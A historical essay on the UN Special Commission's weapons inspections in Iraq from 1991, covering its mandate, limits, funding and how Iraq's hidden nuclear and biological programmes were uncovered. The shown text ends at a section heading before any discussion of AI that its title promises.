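# The UN Special Commission in Iraq, 1991–1998: what imposed inspection achieved, where it failed, and what it implies for inspecting AI

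## What was the Special Commission, and what was it sent to find?

The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, was a body of weapons inspectors that the UN Security Council created in April 1991. Its job was to find Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, see them destroyed, and make sure that Iraq did not build them again. A second team, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, had the same job for nuclear weapons. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire, whereas states that join an arms control treaty volunteer for it. The inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998.

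### The war and the terms of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in early August 1990, after a quarrel over oil production, debts from Iraq's war with Iran and an oilfield on the border. The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace, took up the matter at once. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and have a veto: the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia (then the Soviet Union).

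Most UN decisions are advisory, but Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council bind states, impose sanctions and authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council used all these powers against Iraq within four months of the invasion of Kuwait. On 6 August 1990 it banned nearly all trade with Iraq, apart from medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. On 29 November it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait and authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" after that. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry that reported in 2016, counts South Korea in 1950 as the only earlier case in which the Council had authorised states to help an invaded country in this way.

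A coalition led by the United States began bombing on 17 January 1991 and sent in ground forces in late February. It freed Kuwait within days, and President George H. W. Bush suspended hostilities from midnight on 27 February. Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Several of his elite units got home intact, and by early April he had crushed uprisings in the Shia south and the Kurdish north. The coalition did not occupy the country, so whoever came to disarm Iraq would have to do it while the Iraqi state still controlled the roads, the files and the people who knew where things were.

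The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The resolution required Iraq to accept "unconditionally" the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of all its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the related laboratories, factories and parts. Iraq also had to give up anything usable for a nuclear weapon. The inspectors spent the next seven years looking for these proscribed items.

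The resolution offered Iraq two rewards for compliance. The first was a formal ceasefire, which took effect once Iraq accepted the terms. The second was an end to the ban on buying Iraqi goods, of which oil was by far the most important. The ban would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate the victims of the invasion and had agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Any permanent member could therefore keep the ban in place by withholding its agreement. The Council would review sanctions on civilian imports every sixty days under a much vaguer standard, the "policies and practices" of the Iraqi government. The resolution did not specify what would happen if Iraq accepted the terms and then cheated, beyond a closing promise that the Council would "take such further steps as may be required".

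Iraq accepted on 6 April, under protest, and the ceasefire came into effect on 11 April.

### What outsiders knew in April 1991

Iraq was known to have chemical weapons because it had used them. During the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–1988, the UN Secretary-General sent a doctor, Manuel Dominguez, to examine Iranian patients in European hospitals. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* records that he found the effects of mustard gas, and that most of the patients said it had come in bombs dropped from aircraft. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion of 2003, later estimated that Iraq had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions against Iranian forces and its own Kurdish population.

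Iraq's missiles were just as public. The Iraq Inquiry gives a British count of 86 fired during the 1991 war: 40 at Israel, 44 at Saudi Arabia and two towards Bahrain and Qatar. None of them carried gas. They were Scuds, a Soviet design with a range of about 300 kilometres, and Iraq had rebuilt many of them as the Al Hussein, which could fly about 650 kilometres.

Beyond that, much less was known. According to the Inquiry, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drafts assessments for British ministers, put Iraq's stock of chemical agent at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Analysts had estimated that Iraq's plants could together make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and multiplied that by the two years since the war with Iran. The figure was therefore not a count of actual stock but something close to a worst case, which assumed that every plant had run at full capacity. After May 1991 the committee's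 papers repeated it without explaining where it came from. A later British review of the intelligence identified the danger that analysts could come to treat the number as common knowledge and any lower Iraqi figure as a lie.

On 17 April 1991 the committee judged that Iraq might have up to 600 missiles left, though "probably less". In November 1990 it had reported that Iraq had biological weapons ready for use, namely anthrax and plague. The plague claim was new and rested on a single informant whose reliability nobody had established. The Iraq Survey Group eventually confirmed the anthrax, along with several toxins, but plague does not appear in the Inquiry's summary of the group's findings.

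The nuclear assessment was the weakest. The committee thought that Iraq would need at least three years to build a plant for bomb material and could not have a small stockpile of weapons before 1995. It wrongly assumed that Iraq was enriching uranium (concentrating the isotope that a bomb needs) only with centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had visited in November 1990 and found that no fissile material was missing from Iraq's civil programme. This was correct, but the agency's routine inspections, known as safeguards, covered only what a state had declared, so they did not reach buildings that Iraq had never mentioned.

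The coalition's bombing had not eliminated Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical capability either, though that had been its aim. It wrecked most of the chemical plants and damaged the biological sites without destroying them. It hit most of the key nuclear facilities that the coalition had identified, but left untouched the ones it had not identified.

Many of the sites were also dual-use, meaning they could serve both civilian and prohibited purposes. Equipment that makes pesticide can also make nerve agent, and a fermenter used for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, near Samarra, operated for years under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNMOVIC, the UN body that later replaced UNSCOM. During the war, American aircraft bombed a plant that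 Iraq said made infant formula and allied commanders said made germ weapons. Nobody could tell from an aerial photograph which account was true, so somebody had to go in, look at the equipment, and ask what it was for and where it had come from.

### Two teams, one task

No organisation existed for this work. As UNMOVIC points out, the treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the one against chemical weapons, and nothing comparable existed for missiles. The Council therefore created UNSCOM as its own subsidiary body. It had 21 members, mostly diplomats and arms control experts, and a New York staff of no more than a dozen or so in the first months. Governments lent most of the inspectors and kept paying their salaries. They also provided the aircraft, the laboratories and much of the information.

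Iraq was supposed to pay for this work out of oil sales, but until 1996 it declined to sell oil on the Council's conditions, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. By October 1996, UNSCOM had spent close to $120 million and was within months of having to shut down.

The Council used an existing agency, the IAEA, for the nuclear inspections, but did so cautiously. It gave the task to the IAEA's Director General personally, and he set up an Iraq Action Team outside the agency's safeguards department. UNSCOM assisted the team, and only UNSCOM could designate undeclared nuclear sites for inspection. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later gave three reasons for this arrangement in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The IAEA answers to a board and a general conference of its member states, which made it poorly suited to fast, coercive work.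 The inspections might also expose bomb designs, which the Council did not want to spread. Finally, entering a site that a sovereign state had not declared was a political act, and the Council wanted its own organ to be responsible for it. Ekéus was hardly a neutral judge of who should have held that power, but the record of safeguards in Iraq supports his main point.

The split between the IAEA and UNSCOM worked from the start. The IAEA carried out the first inspection between 14 and 22 May 1991, mostly at Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research centre, with one short-notice visit to Tarmiya, a site UNSCOM had designated. Thorne writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the agency had to find trained teams almost immediately and pay for them with money it had not budgeted. UNSCOM's own first inspection, for chemical weapons, followed on 9 June.

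An exchange of letters with Iraq in May gave the inspectors very wide rights, including unannounced visits to declared and undeclared sites. SIPRI's *Iraq*, a fact sheet written seven years into the work, called UNSCOM "the most intrusive verification regime ever devised". It also noted that ordinary arms control, unlike this case, starts from the assumption that the parties are complying.

### The people

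Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, was a Swedish diplomat with long experience of disarmament talks, including those on the chemical weapons treaty. His first deputy was Robert Gallucci, an American. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over in 1997 and served until mid-1999, so he was in charge during the last crises and the inspectors' departure.

For most of these years, both of the Commission's chairmen had to bargain with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, over sites, documents and deadlines. He had been foreign minister during the war and had met the American Secretary of State, James Baker, in Geneva in January 1991 in a last, failed attempt to avert it.

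### A declaration in fifteen days

The resolution set short deadlines. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything it had to give up. The Secretary-General had 45 days to produce a plan for setting up UNSCOM and for Iraq's surrender of the weapons, and the plan had to be carried out within 45 days of the Council's approval. The Council approved it on 17 June, so under this schedule Iraq should have handed over its weapons by the first days of August 1991. Plans for long-term monitoring were due within 120 days of the resolution.

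Iraq met the first deadline. On 18 April it delivered one letter to the UN in New York and another to the IAEA in Vienna. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq declared in the New York letter that it had some chemical weapons and materials, 53 long-range missiles, and no biological weapons programme. Diplomats working from a preliminary translation told reporters there were 52 missiles. Iraq published the contents the next day, and they included 11,131 chemical warheads, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' daily chronology entry *Friday, April 19, 1991*.

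So Iraq was admitting to a substantial arsenal. The letter even listed 30 chemical warheads for Iraq's Scuds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Tells of Chemical Arms Cache* (1991). Many strategists had supposed that Iraq had fired no gas at Israel or Saudi Arabia because it did not know how to put gas on a missile. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Abdul Amir Anbari, complained that the resolution was "one-sided" because weapons were a problem across the whole region, but he promised that inspectors could go wherever they liked.

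In the Vienna letter, Iraq claimed that it had no nuclear weapons and no weapons-grade material beyond what the IAEA already had under safeguards. One American official called the letter "a lot less than minimal". A fuller nuclear list on 27 April still covered only material that Iraq had already reported to the IAEA, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

In April 1991 Iraq declared 53 missiles, a day after Britain had estimated that it might have as many as 600. Nobody outside Iraq could then say how much of the gap was due to Iraqi deceit and how much to Western guesswork. Iraq revised its declaration within a month, on 16 May, adding chemical weapons and adjusting the missile figures.

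Under the timetable, Iraq would disclose its weapons, UNSCOM would check the disclosure, and the weapons would be eliminated. This came close to working for the missiles that Iraq had declared, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 of them in July 1991. Destroying the chemical weapons took until June 1994, partly because plants that could do it safely had to be built first. But every deadline in the resolution assumed that Iraq would disclose honestly, and the resolution set no timetable for a search if it didn't.

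### Timeline

The dates up to February 1998 follow the Iraq Inquiry and the UNSCOM chronology.

- **August 1990:** Iraq invades Kuwait, and the Security Council imposes sanctions.
- **3 April 1991:** The Council adopts Resolution 687, which creates UNSCOM.
- **18 April 1991:** Iraq makes its first declaration.
- **9 June 1991:** UNSCOM begins its first inspection.
- **19 March 1992:** Iraq admits to more missiles and chemical weapons, and says it secretly destroyed most of them in 1991.
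- **26 November 1993:** Iraq accepts long-term monitoring of its industry.
- **8 August 1995:** Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan.
- **23 February 1998:** The UN and Iraq agree on special procedures for eight presidential sites.
- **December 1998:** The inspectors leave, and American and British air strikes begin within hours.
- **December 1999:** The Council replaces UNSCOM with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC.

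## What could the inspectors do under the resolutions, and what could they not?

The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, look at anything and question anyone about it. The Security Council set out these rights in stages between April and October 1991, but gave the inspectors no means of enforcing them. When an Iraqi guard refused to open a gate, the inspectors could only protest and report to New York.

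### What Iraq had to give up

The mandate came from section C of Resolution 687. Paragraph 8 covered laboratories and factories as well as weapons, so a research building could be proscribed even if it had never held a weapon. Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological items over to UNSCOM and destroy the proscribed missiles itself while inspectors watched. Paragraph 12 put all of Iraq's bomb-usable nuclear material under the exclusive control of the IAEA, which would remove it. Under paragraph 10, Iraq had to promise never to acquire any of these things again, and the Secretary-General had to draw up a plan for checking that it kept the promise.

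Paragraph 9 required Iraq to declare what it held and where, but it also provided for "the designation of any additional locations by the Special Commission itself". This power made UNSCOM unusual. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, it could add any site it chose to Iraq's list, and nothing in the resolution required it to give Iraq a reason.

### How the powers grew

Resolution 687 left out the practical details of inspection, so the UN and Iraq settled them in an exchange of letters that came into force on 14 May 1991. Under the main terms, quoted in the United Nations account of the Commission, inspectors could enter and leave Iraq without delay and move around it without notice. They could visit any site, "above or below ground", and any number of sites at once. They could copy records, conduct interviews, install equipment, take photographs from the ground or the air, and send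 samples abroad for analysis. They also had the legal immunities of UN experts on mission.

Iraq did not always respect these rights. In November 1996 it stopped UNSCOM from taking the remains of missile engines out of the country for analysis, and it did not allow this until February 1997.

The 45-day timetable in Resolution 687 left it unclear what authority the inspectors would have afterwards. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 699 (1991)*, adopted unanimously on 17 June, confirmed that UNSCOM and the IAEA could continue until they had finished. It also made Iraq liable for the full cost.

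The next extension followed a confrontation in late June, when Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. A high-level UN mission went to Baghdad and returned with promises of full cooperation, but the Council was not satisfied with what it learned over the following weeks. On 15 August it adopted Resolution 707 by fifteen votes to none. The text, printed in *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991), condemned Iraq's conduct as a "material breach" of the ceasefire terms.

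Resolution 707 demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of every weapons programme, a phrase that UNSCOM and Iraq argued over for the next seven years. It extended the inspectors' right of access to records and vehicles, and allowed UNSCOM to fly its own aeroplanes and helicopters throughout Iraq and choose which airfields to use. Iraq had to stop all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry, and could not move or destroy anything connected with its weapons programmes without UNSCOM's prior consent. Iraq later admitted that it had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared missiles and chemical weapons in the summer of 1991.

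On 6 September, Iraq blocked the first team that tried to use helicopters. On 24 September, the Council's president announced that the Council took a letter from Iraq as unconditional acceptance of Resolution 707. The president also reiterated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection. But early in 1992, according to the United Nations chronology, a special mission to Baghdad found that Iraq was rejecting any obligation under the resolution.

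The last big addition to the inspectors' powers was ongoing monitoring, the long-term surveillance of Iraqi industry. On 11 October, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 715 (1991)* approved two plans for it, one for UNSCOM and one for the IAEA. Iraq now had to report regularly on any site or material, civilian or military, that could serve a prohibited purpose, admit inspectors to such places at any time, and accept whomever UNSCOM sent. All fifteen Council members voted in favour, including Cuba, which had opposed Resolution 687 in April, and Ecuador and Yemen, which had abstained on it.

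### Iraq's case against the mandate

Anbari, Iraq's ambassador, spoke before that vote, and the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991) gives his objections at length. His main legal argument was that the plan went beyond the resolution it was meant to carry out. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 687 dealt with banned weapons, he said, but the plan covered civilian factories, medical research and anything else that "might be used" for a banned purpose. He also objected that, although only the Council could amend the plan, UNSCOM could rewrite its four annexes, which held most of the detailed obligations, and inform the Council afterwards. He asked whether the UN Charter let the Council delegate that authority.

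His political complaint was that Iraq had accepted Resolution 687 in the belief that sanctions would then ease, but had received more resolutions instead. He said Iraq was now hostage to "one or two States with veto power". He called the plan a permanent trusteeship, compared it to colonial rule by a High Commissioner, and warned other governments that they might be next.

The British ambassador, Sir David Hannay, replied that Iraq had only itself to blame for the attention to civilian industry. It had called its nuclear weapons programme "Petrochemicals Project Number 3" and had imported parts for a giant gun as pipes for a petrochemical plant. Thomas Pickering, for the United States, said that the Council had heard much the same speech before every resolution on Iraq, and that Iraq had always complied in the end, if grudgingly.

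Hannay had the stronger argument about civilian sites. Paragraph 10 called for checks on Iraq's promise not to make nerve agent, and nobody can check that without looking inside pesticide plants. Anbari's point about the annexes was stronger, and neither ambassador answered it or his complaint about permanence. The UN Security Council set no end date for monitoring in Resolution 715.

Iraq declared the plans unlawful that month and refused to accept them for two years. In January 1993 UNSCOM improvised by sending a team to monitor the Ibn al-Haytham centre, where many engineers from the banned programmes were designing missiles of permitted range. Iraq let the team in, but stated in writing that it was doing so under Resolution 687.

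Iraq's reason for not accepting Resolution 715 became clearer in April. UNSCOM's *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) quotes General Amer Rashid, the head of Iraq's military industries, telling an inspector that Iraq would discuss the resolution only together with paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the clause on ending the oil embargo. So whatever the legal merits, Iraq was also withholding its acceptance to bargain over the embargo. In June it refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at two missile test stands, but relented after the Council warned of serious consequences. It accepted Resolution 715 on 26 November 1993.

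Refusing monitoring also hurt Iraq. In the spring of 1993 UNSCOM ordered Iraq to give up equipment at Fallujah that it had bought to make ingredients for chemical weapons. Iraq asked to use the equipment for insecticide instead and offered "practical guarantees". UNSCOM insisted that the equipment be destroyed, saying that Iraq could quickly convert it back and that the inspectors could not vouch for any equipment while Iraq rejected monitoring.

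### Who had to prove what

UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), a long report on Iraq's disarmament, describes a three-step system. Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and the proscribed items would then be destroyed under supervision. Iraq's duty to disclose was the heaviest of these. UNSCOM could report that Iraq had failed to comply if Iraq's account was incomplete or the inspectors could not confirm it, even if they had found no hidden weapon.

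In practice, UNSCOM did much more than checking. It wrote that Iraq's poor disclosures, secret destruction and concealment had forced it into "a degree of forensic work which was never intended". Iraq also sometimes withheld documents it called irrelevant, and UNSCOM replied that it was for the Commission to judge what was relevant.

In August 1998 Iraq tried to shift the burden of proof to UNSCOM. It argued that UNSCOM must declare that Iraq had met all its obligations unless the inspectors could show that it still had prohibited items. This demand reflects an ordinary sense of fairness. A state that really has destroyed its weapons and lost the paperwork may have no way of proving it, and more inspections will not help if there is nothing left to find.

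UNSCOM rejected the demand as contrary to the system the Council had set up. It also argued on practical grounds that Iraq controlled "access to the most fundamental information", so a rule that cleared Iraq whenever inspectors found nothing would carry a high risk of serious error. UNSCOM had good evidence for this. Before 1995 it had accepted many Iraqi declarations at face value and reported favourable conclusions to the Council, then had to revise them when Iraq released documents it had been hiding. It remained convinced that Iraq still had records that could settle the matter.

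UNSCOM's position was sounder, given what it knew. But the Council never defined how much evidence would be enough under the rule, and a true denial without documents looked the same as a lie. According to *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004), searches after 2002 showed that only a modest missile programme and people's knowledge had remained.

### What the Commission lacked

In his speech of October 1991, Anbari asked mockingly, "Would the Special Commission come to Iraq on tanks?" He had identified the gap in the mandate, since UNSCOM had no troops and the exchange of letters made Iraq responsible for the inspectors' safety.

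On 22 February 1993, for example, a UNSCOM helicopter was watching a site near Baghdad to make sure that nobody removed missiles while inspectors went in on the ground. The Iraqi escort radioed that it would shoot the helicopter down if it did not turn away, and the crew could see anti-aircraft guns tracking them. The chief inspector ordered them to withdraw. Iraq later let the helicopter cover one side of the site until it ran low on fuel, and allowed another flight after a protest. General Rashid said that such threats were standard military practice. UNSCOM could only report the incident to the Council.

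UNSCOM also had no intelligence service. In June 1993 its Information Assessment Unit in New York consisted of five weapons experts, two advisers on aerial photographs and five support staff. It depended on governments for most of what it knew about Iraq's foreign purchases. According to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, many governments were at first reluctant to share information that could embarrass them. In January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraqi procurement.

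Money was a constant problem in the early years. UNSCOM received nothing from UN members' regular dues or from Iraq. By June 1993 it had raised $42.4 million, about three quarters of it from Saudi Arabia. Some of the rest was loans from Japan and the United States. UNSCOM had already spent nearly $40 million and needed almost as much again to reach the end of the year. One contract, to remove used reactor fuel from Iraq, cost $24.6 million and had first claim on any new money. UNSCOM said it ran on a "shoestring budget" and complained that it could not plan properly. In December, Deseret News' *U.N. Panel with Important Task of Watching Iraq Is Nearly Broke* (1993) put total spending at nearly $80 million, close to UNSCOM's own forecast.

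UNSCOM had steady funding only after December 1996, when Iraq began selling oil under UN control and part of the proceeds went to the commission. By then it was spending about $25–30 million a year in cash. Over its lifetime, governments also supplied aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice its cash spending. A British minister told Parliament that the United States gave the most (Hansard, *HL Deb 01 December 1997 vol 583 cc141-2WA*, 1997).

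Most of the staff were on loan as well. In June 1993 UNSCOM had 140 positions: 83 in Baghdad, 32 in New York and 25 in Bahrain, where teams assembled and trained. It paid for about fifty of them. Governments lent the other staff for three to twelve months, so many left soon after learning the job. One commissioner also left to run verification for the new chemical weapons treaty organisation, and another soon resigned to join him.

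By borrowing staff from governments, UNSCOM quickly got specialists it could never have afforded. But each inspection mission had its own short-term team, and the inspectors' salaries and careers depended on their home governments. UNMOVIC, its successor, hired and paid its own inspectors on UN contracts. As Rosenberg explains, this brought them under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government.

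Finally, UNSCOM could offer Iraq almost nothing in return for progress, because it could not lift or ease sanctions. Since the oil embargo was all or nothing, settling every question about missiles would have brought Iraq no relief while the biological questions stayed open. In August 1996 the Council reminded Iraq that only full compliance would allow UNSCOM's chairman to report favourably.

The only concession a chairman could offer Iraq was a gentler style of inspection, which meant giving up some of the inspectors' own right of access. In April 1994 UNSCOM and the IAEA promised to use their rights with respect for Iraq's sovereignty, security and "dignity". In June 1996, after Iraq had turned inspectors away from several sites, Ekéus agreed to special entry procedures for places that Iraq called sensitive.

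## How were the undeclared programmes found?

Site visits, foreign intelligence, trade records, long interviews and Iraqi mistakes exposed Iraq's secret nuclear and biological programmes, in combinations that differed from case to case. In 1991 nuclear inspectors knew what to look for from reconnaissance photographs and a human source. In 1995 UNSCOM used sales records from Western companies to confront Iraq about its biological weapons, and a few weeks later a general's defection led to the disclosure of much of the rest.

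### The calutrons

The first IAEA team flew to Iraq in May 1991 to check the declared uranium and look for centrifuges. Checking the uranium was fairly easy. Thorne, who later led an inspection himself, writes that Iraqi staff helped the team and readily showed it the pits in farmland where they had buried used reactor fuel at the height of the bombing. Allied bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha. The Iraqis had then removed the equipment, and in one area they had apparently wrecked buildings further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide the evidence.

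Tarmiya was more puzzling. Iraq said it made transformers there, but the team noticed that the site had needed a huge amount of electricity and had many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted a transformer factory. The inspectors took photographs and went home without an explanation.

Reconnaissance cameras photographed Iraqi crews digging up disc-shaped objects outside Tuwaitha and taking them away as soon as the inspectors had left. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines the United States had used to enrich uranium for its first bombs and had then abandoned for a better method. American analysts could not work out what the discs were until a human source helped to explain them, according to Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Experts who had worked on the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s also studied the photographs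 from Tarmiya.

A calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply than those of the heavier ones, so pockets can catch the two kinds separately. A bomb needs the lighter kind. The process takes a great deal of power and labour, but the calutron's design was in the open literature and much of the equipment was easy to buy, as the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) points out.

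The second team, of 18 people, arrived on 22 June to look for the magnets. It knew that Iraq had taken them to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, but soldiers turned the team away on 23 and 25 June. When the soldiers let it in on 26 June, the equipment was gone, according to a caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. Tucker writes that UNSCOM's headquarters in New York then tracked the trucks to a military transport depot at Fallujah with the help of American satellite intelligence, and sent the location to the team over a secure link.

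On 28 June the inspectors arrived at Fallujah without warning. While they argued with the guards at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the load was uncovered, and several vehicles had stalled. The inspectors photographed coils, magnet parts and vacuum chambers, and Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive them off.

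The UN Security Council (1991) complained the same day that the Iraqi military had also ignored a request to leave everything on the site in place. President Bush called the incident an "incontrovertible, unarguable" violation of the ceasefire and did not rule out force. Within hours Saddam Hussein ordered his government to cooperate fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). On 7 July Iraq declared that it had worked on three methods of enrichment, and it declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

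The inspectors already had a strong technical case by then. They had re-examined Tarmiya on 24 June with calutrons in mind. The main hall had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, a cooled and purified water system, and platforms with room for about a hundred separators. It had none of the metalworking or coil-winding capacity that a transformer factory needs. At Al Hamath, next to Tuwaitha, an Iraqi escort described two empty halls as a truck repair shop, and Iraqi officials later called them a machine shop. One of the overhead cranes bore the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and one was strongly magnetised. The IAEA concluded that Tarmiya had never operated and was still 6 to 18 months from starting. It estimated that a handful of test machines at Tuwaitha could have made at most 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

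Neither access nor aerial imagery had been enough on its own. In May inspectors had walked through Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, and failed to recognise it because they were looking for centrifuges. The intelligence agencies had not identified the discs from the air either, and needed photographs from inside the plant to help identify them. The inspectors were also lucky that the Iraqi crews acted in haste. If the crews had left the magnets in the ground for another month, the second team might have had nothing to chase.

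### The car park

In July 1991 Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but not to designing a bomb. The proof of bomb design came from Iraq's own files. In September the sixth nuclear team raided two office buildings in central Baghdad that American intelligence had identified. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the IAEA was only nominally in charge. Kelley, an American who became a deputy leader of the Action Team in 1992, writes that Americans led the raids and made up about 90 per cent of the team. Many members were Arabic linguists, because the team had to decide on the spot which of thousands of pages to take.

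The inspectors went in before dawn. At the first building, Iraqi officials took documents back from them. At the second, a day later, the inspectors refused to give up what they had found, and Iraqi officials would not let them leave the car park with it. The standoff lasted four days by UNSCOM's count and three days and nights by Thorne's, and was televised around the world. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council issued a statement threatening that member states would enforce the inspectors' rights.

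Two progress reports in Arabic mattered most. A searcher recognised what they were, and the team quickly smuggled them out of the country. The inspectors learned from one of them that Iraq had been working on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material until it detonates. Iraqi scientists had done the theoretical calculations for a simple design. They were developing the initiator, which starts the chain reaction, and had begun work on the firing system. The team also took payrolls and organisation charts, which gave it an idea of the programme's size and funding.

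Later teams could also question Iraq about the reports. On 14 October, during the next inspection, Iraq admitted that it had done research on making a weapon. A week later it admitted that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for that purpose. But according to the United Nations account of the eighth team's mission in November, Iraqi officials still gave vague and general answers, especially to questions based on the seized reports.

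The seized documents did not reach the period from June 1990 to June 1991, however. Iraq later gave the IAEA a 198-page progress report covering those months by the Al Atheer team, which designed the weapon. Iraqi staff had issued the report on 10 September 1991, about two weeks before the raids, but the inspectors did not get it.

American intelligence identified the buildings to search, and the right of access let the team enter them. By Iraq's own standards, the documents the team found there should have been kept elsewhere, and Thorne attributes their presence to a security lapse. Interviews contributed little until the inspectors had documents to show the people they questioned.

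For the centrifuge programme, inspectors relied more on trade records. Western governments had followed Iraq's purchases for years and sent specialists from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Kelley writes that in the field they looked for the exact serial numbers of machines they knew suppliers had delivered. Iraq also revealed the centrifuge plant at Al Furat by accident, declaring it without realising that Western intelligence did not know about it.

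### Seventeen tons of growth medium

The biological programme had nothing as conspicuous as a hall with a 100-megawatt power supply. Iraq said in April 1991 that it had no such programme. In August it told the first biological inspection team that it had done some research "for defensive military purposes", and it kept to that story for nearly four years.

UNSCOM doubted Iraq's account early on, partly because people seemed to be missing from it. Iraq had named only ten scientists. The inspectors had met top officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between, so they inferred that Iraq was hiding its middle managers. They eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme.

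Inspectors also had doubts about Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide there. But the plant's spray drier could produce particles that were too fine to settle on crops and the right size to hang in the air and lodge deep in someone's lungs. Many inspectors still concluded that Iraq could not have made germ weapons at Al Hakam, because the plant had no barriers to protect its workers from infection. They assumed that Iraqi managers cared as much about safety as Western ones. Iraq later admitted that it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin (the poison that causes botulism) at the site.

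The decisive evidence came from outside Iraq. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections, while anyone making germ weapons needs it in bulk. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons, which left 17 unexplained.

Iraqi officials said the missing medium had been for medical tests. They said they had sent it to four regional clinics, and that all four had burned down in the riots after the Gulf War.

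UNSCOM checked this against what it knew about hospitals and the orders. From 1987 to 1994, all of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of such medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them about eighty years. The types Iraq had bought in bulk were not the ones hospitals use most, but they were suitable for growing anthrax. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but Iraq had ordered drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, takes these three points from an April 1995 UN report to the Security Council, and the tonnages from a newspaper story about UNSCOM's findings from the same week.

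On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but it still denied having put any agent into weapons. UNSCOM attributes the admission to its investigations and to "irrefutable evidence". Tucker's phrase, "strong circumstantial evidence", is more accurate. UNSCOM could prove from the sales records that Iraq had bought enough growth medium for mass production and was lying about where it had gone, but not how much agent Iraq had made or whether it had loaded any into bombs.

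The timing also suggests that evidence was not the only pressure on Iraq. In the same month Iraq threatened to end all cooperation unless it saw progress towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. France and Russia wanted sanctions lifted, but Tucker writes that UNSCOM's findings had persuaded the Council to keep them. Iraq therefore had good reason to settle the biological question, and a partial admission may have looked like the least damaging way to do so.

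UNSCOM's way of conducting interviews made supplier data more useful. In the early years Iraqi officials would work out what the inspectors already knew and then confess to roughly that much. The inspectors responded by withholding some of what they knew, so an official who did not know which invoices UNSCOM had could not be sure which lies it could disprove. They also questioned the same senior people repeatedly over several years, returning each time to the contradictions in earlier answers. Iraqi minders videotaped the sessions and usually kept junior staff away, and the officials came well coached, but occasionally one of them let something slip.

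The method depended on foreign companies and governments, which did not always help. Iraq handed over a list of chemical purchases that it claimed was complete. According to a report quoted in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, some descriptions of the goods were too general to check, and UNSCOM had difficulty getting the supplier governments to confirm the details.

### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

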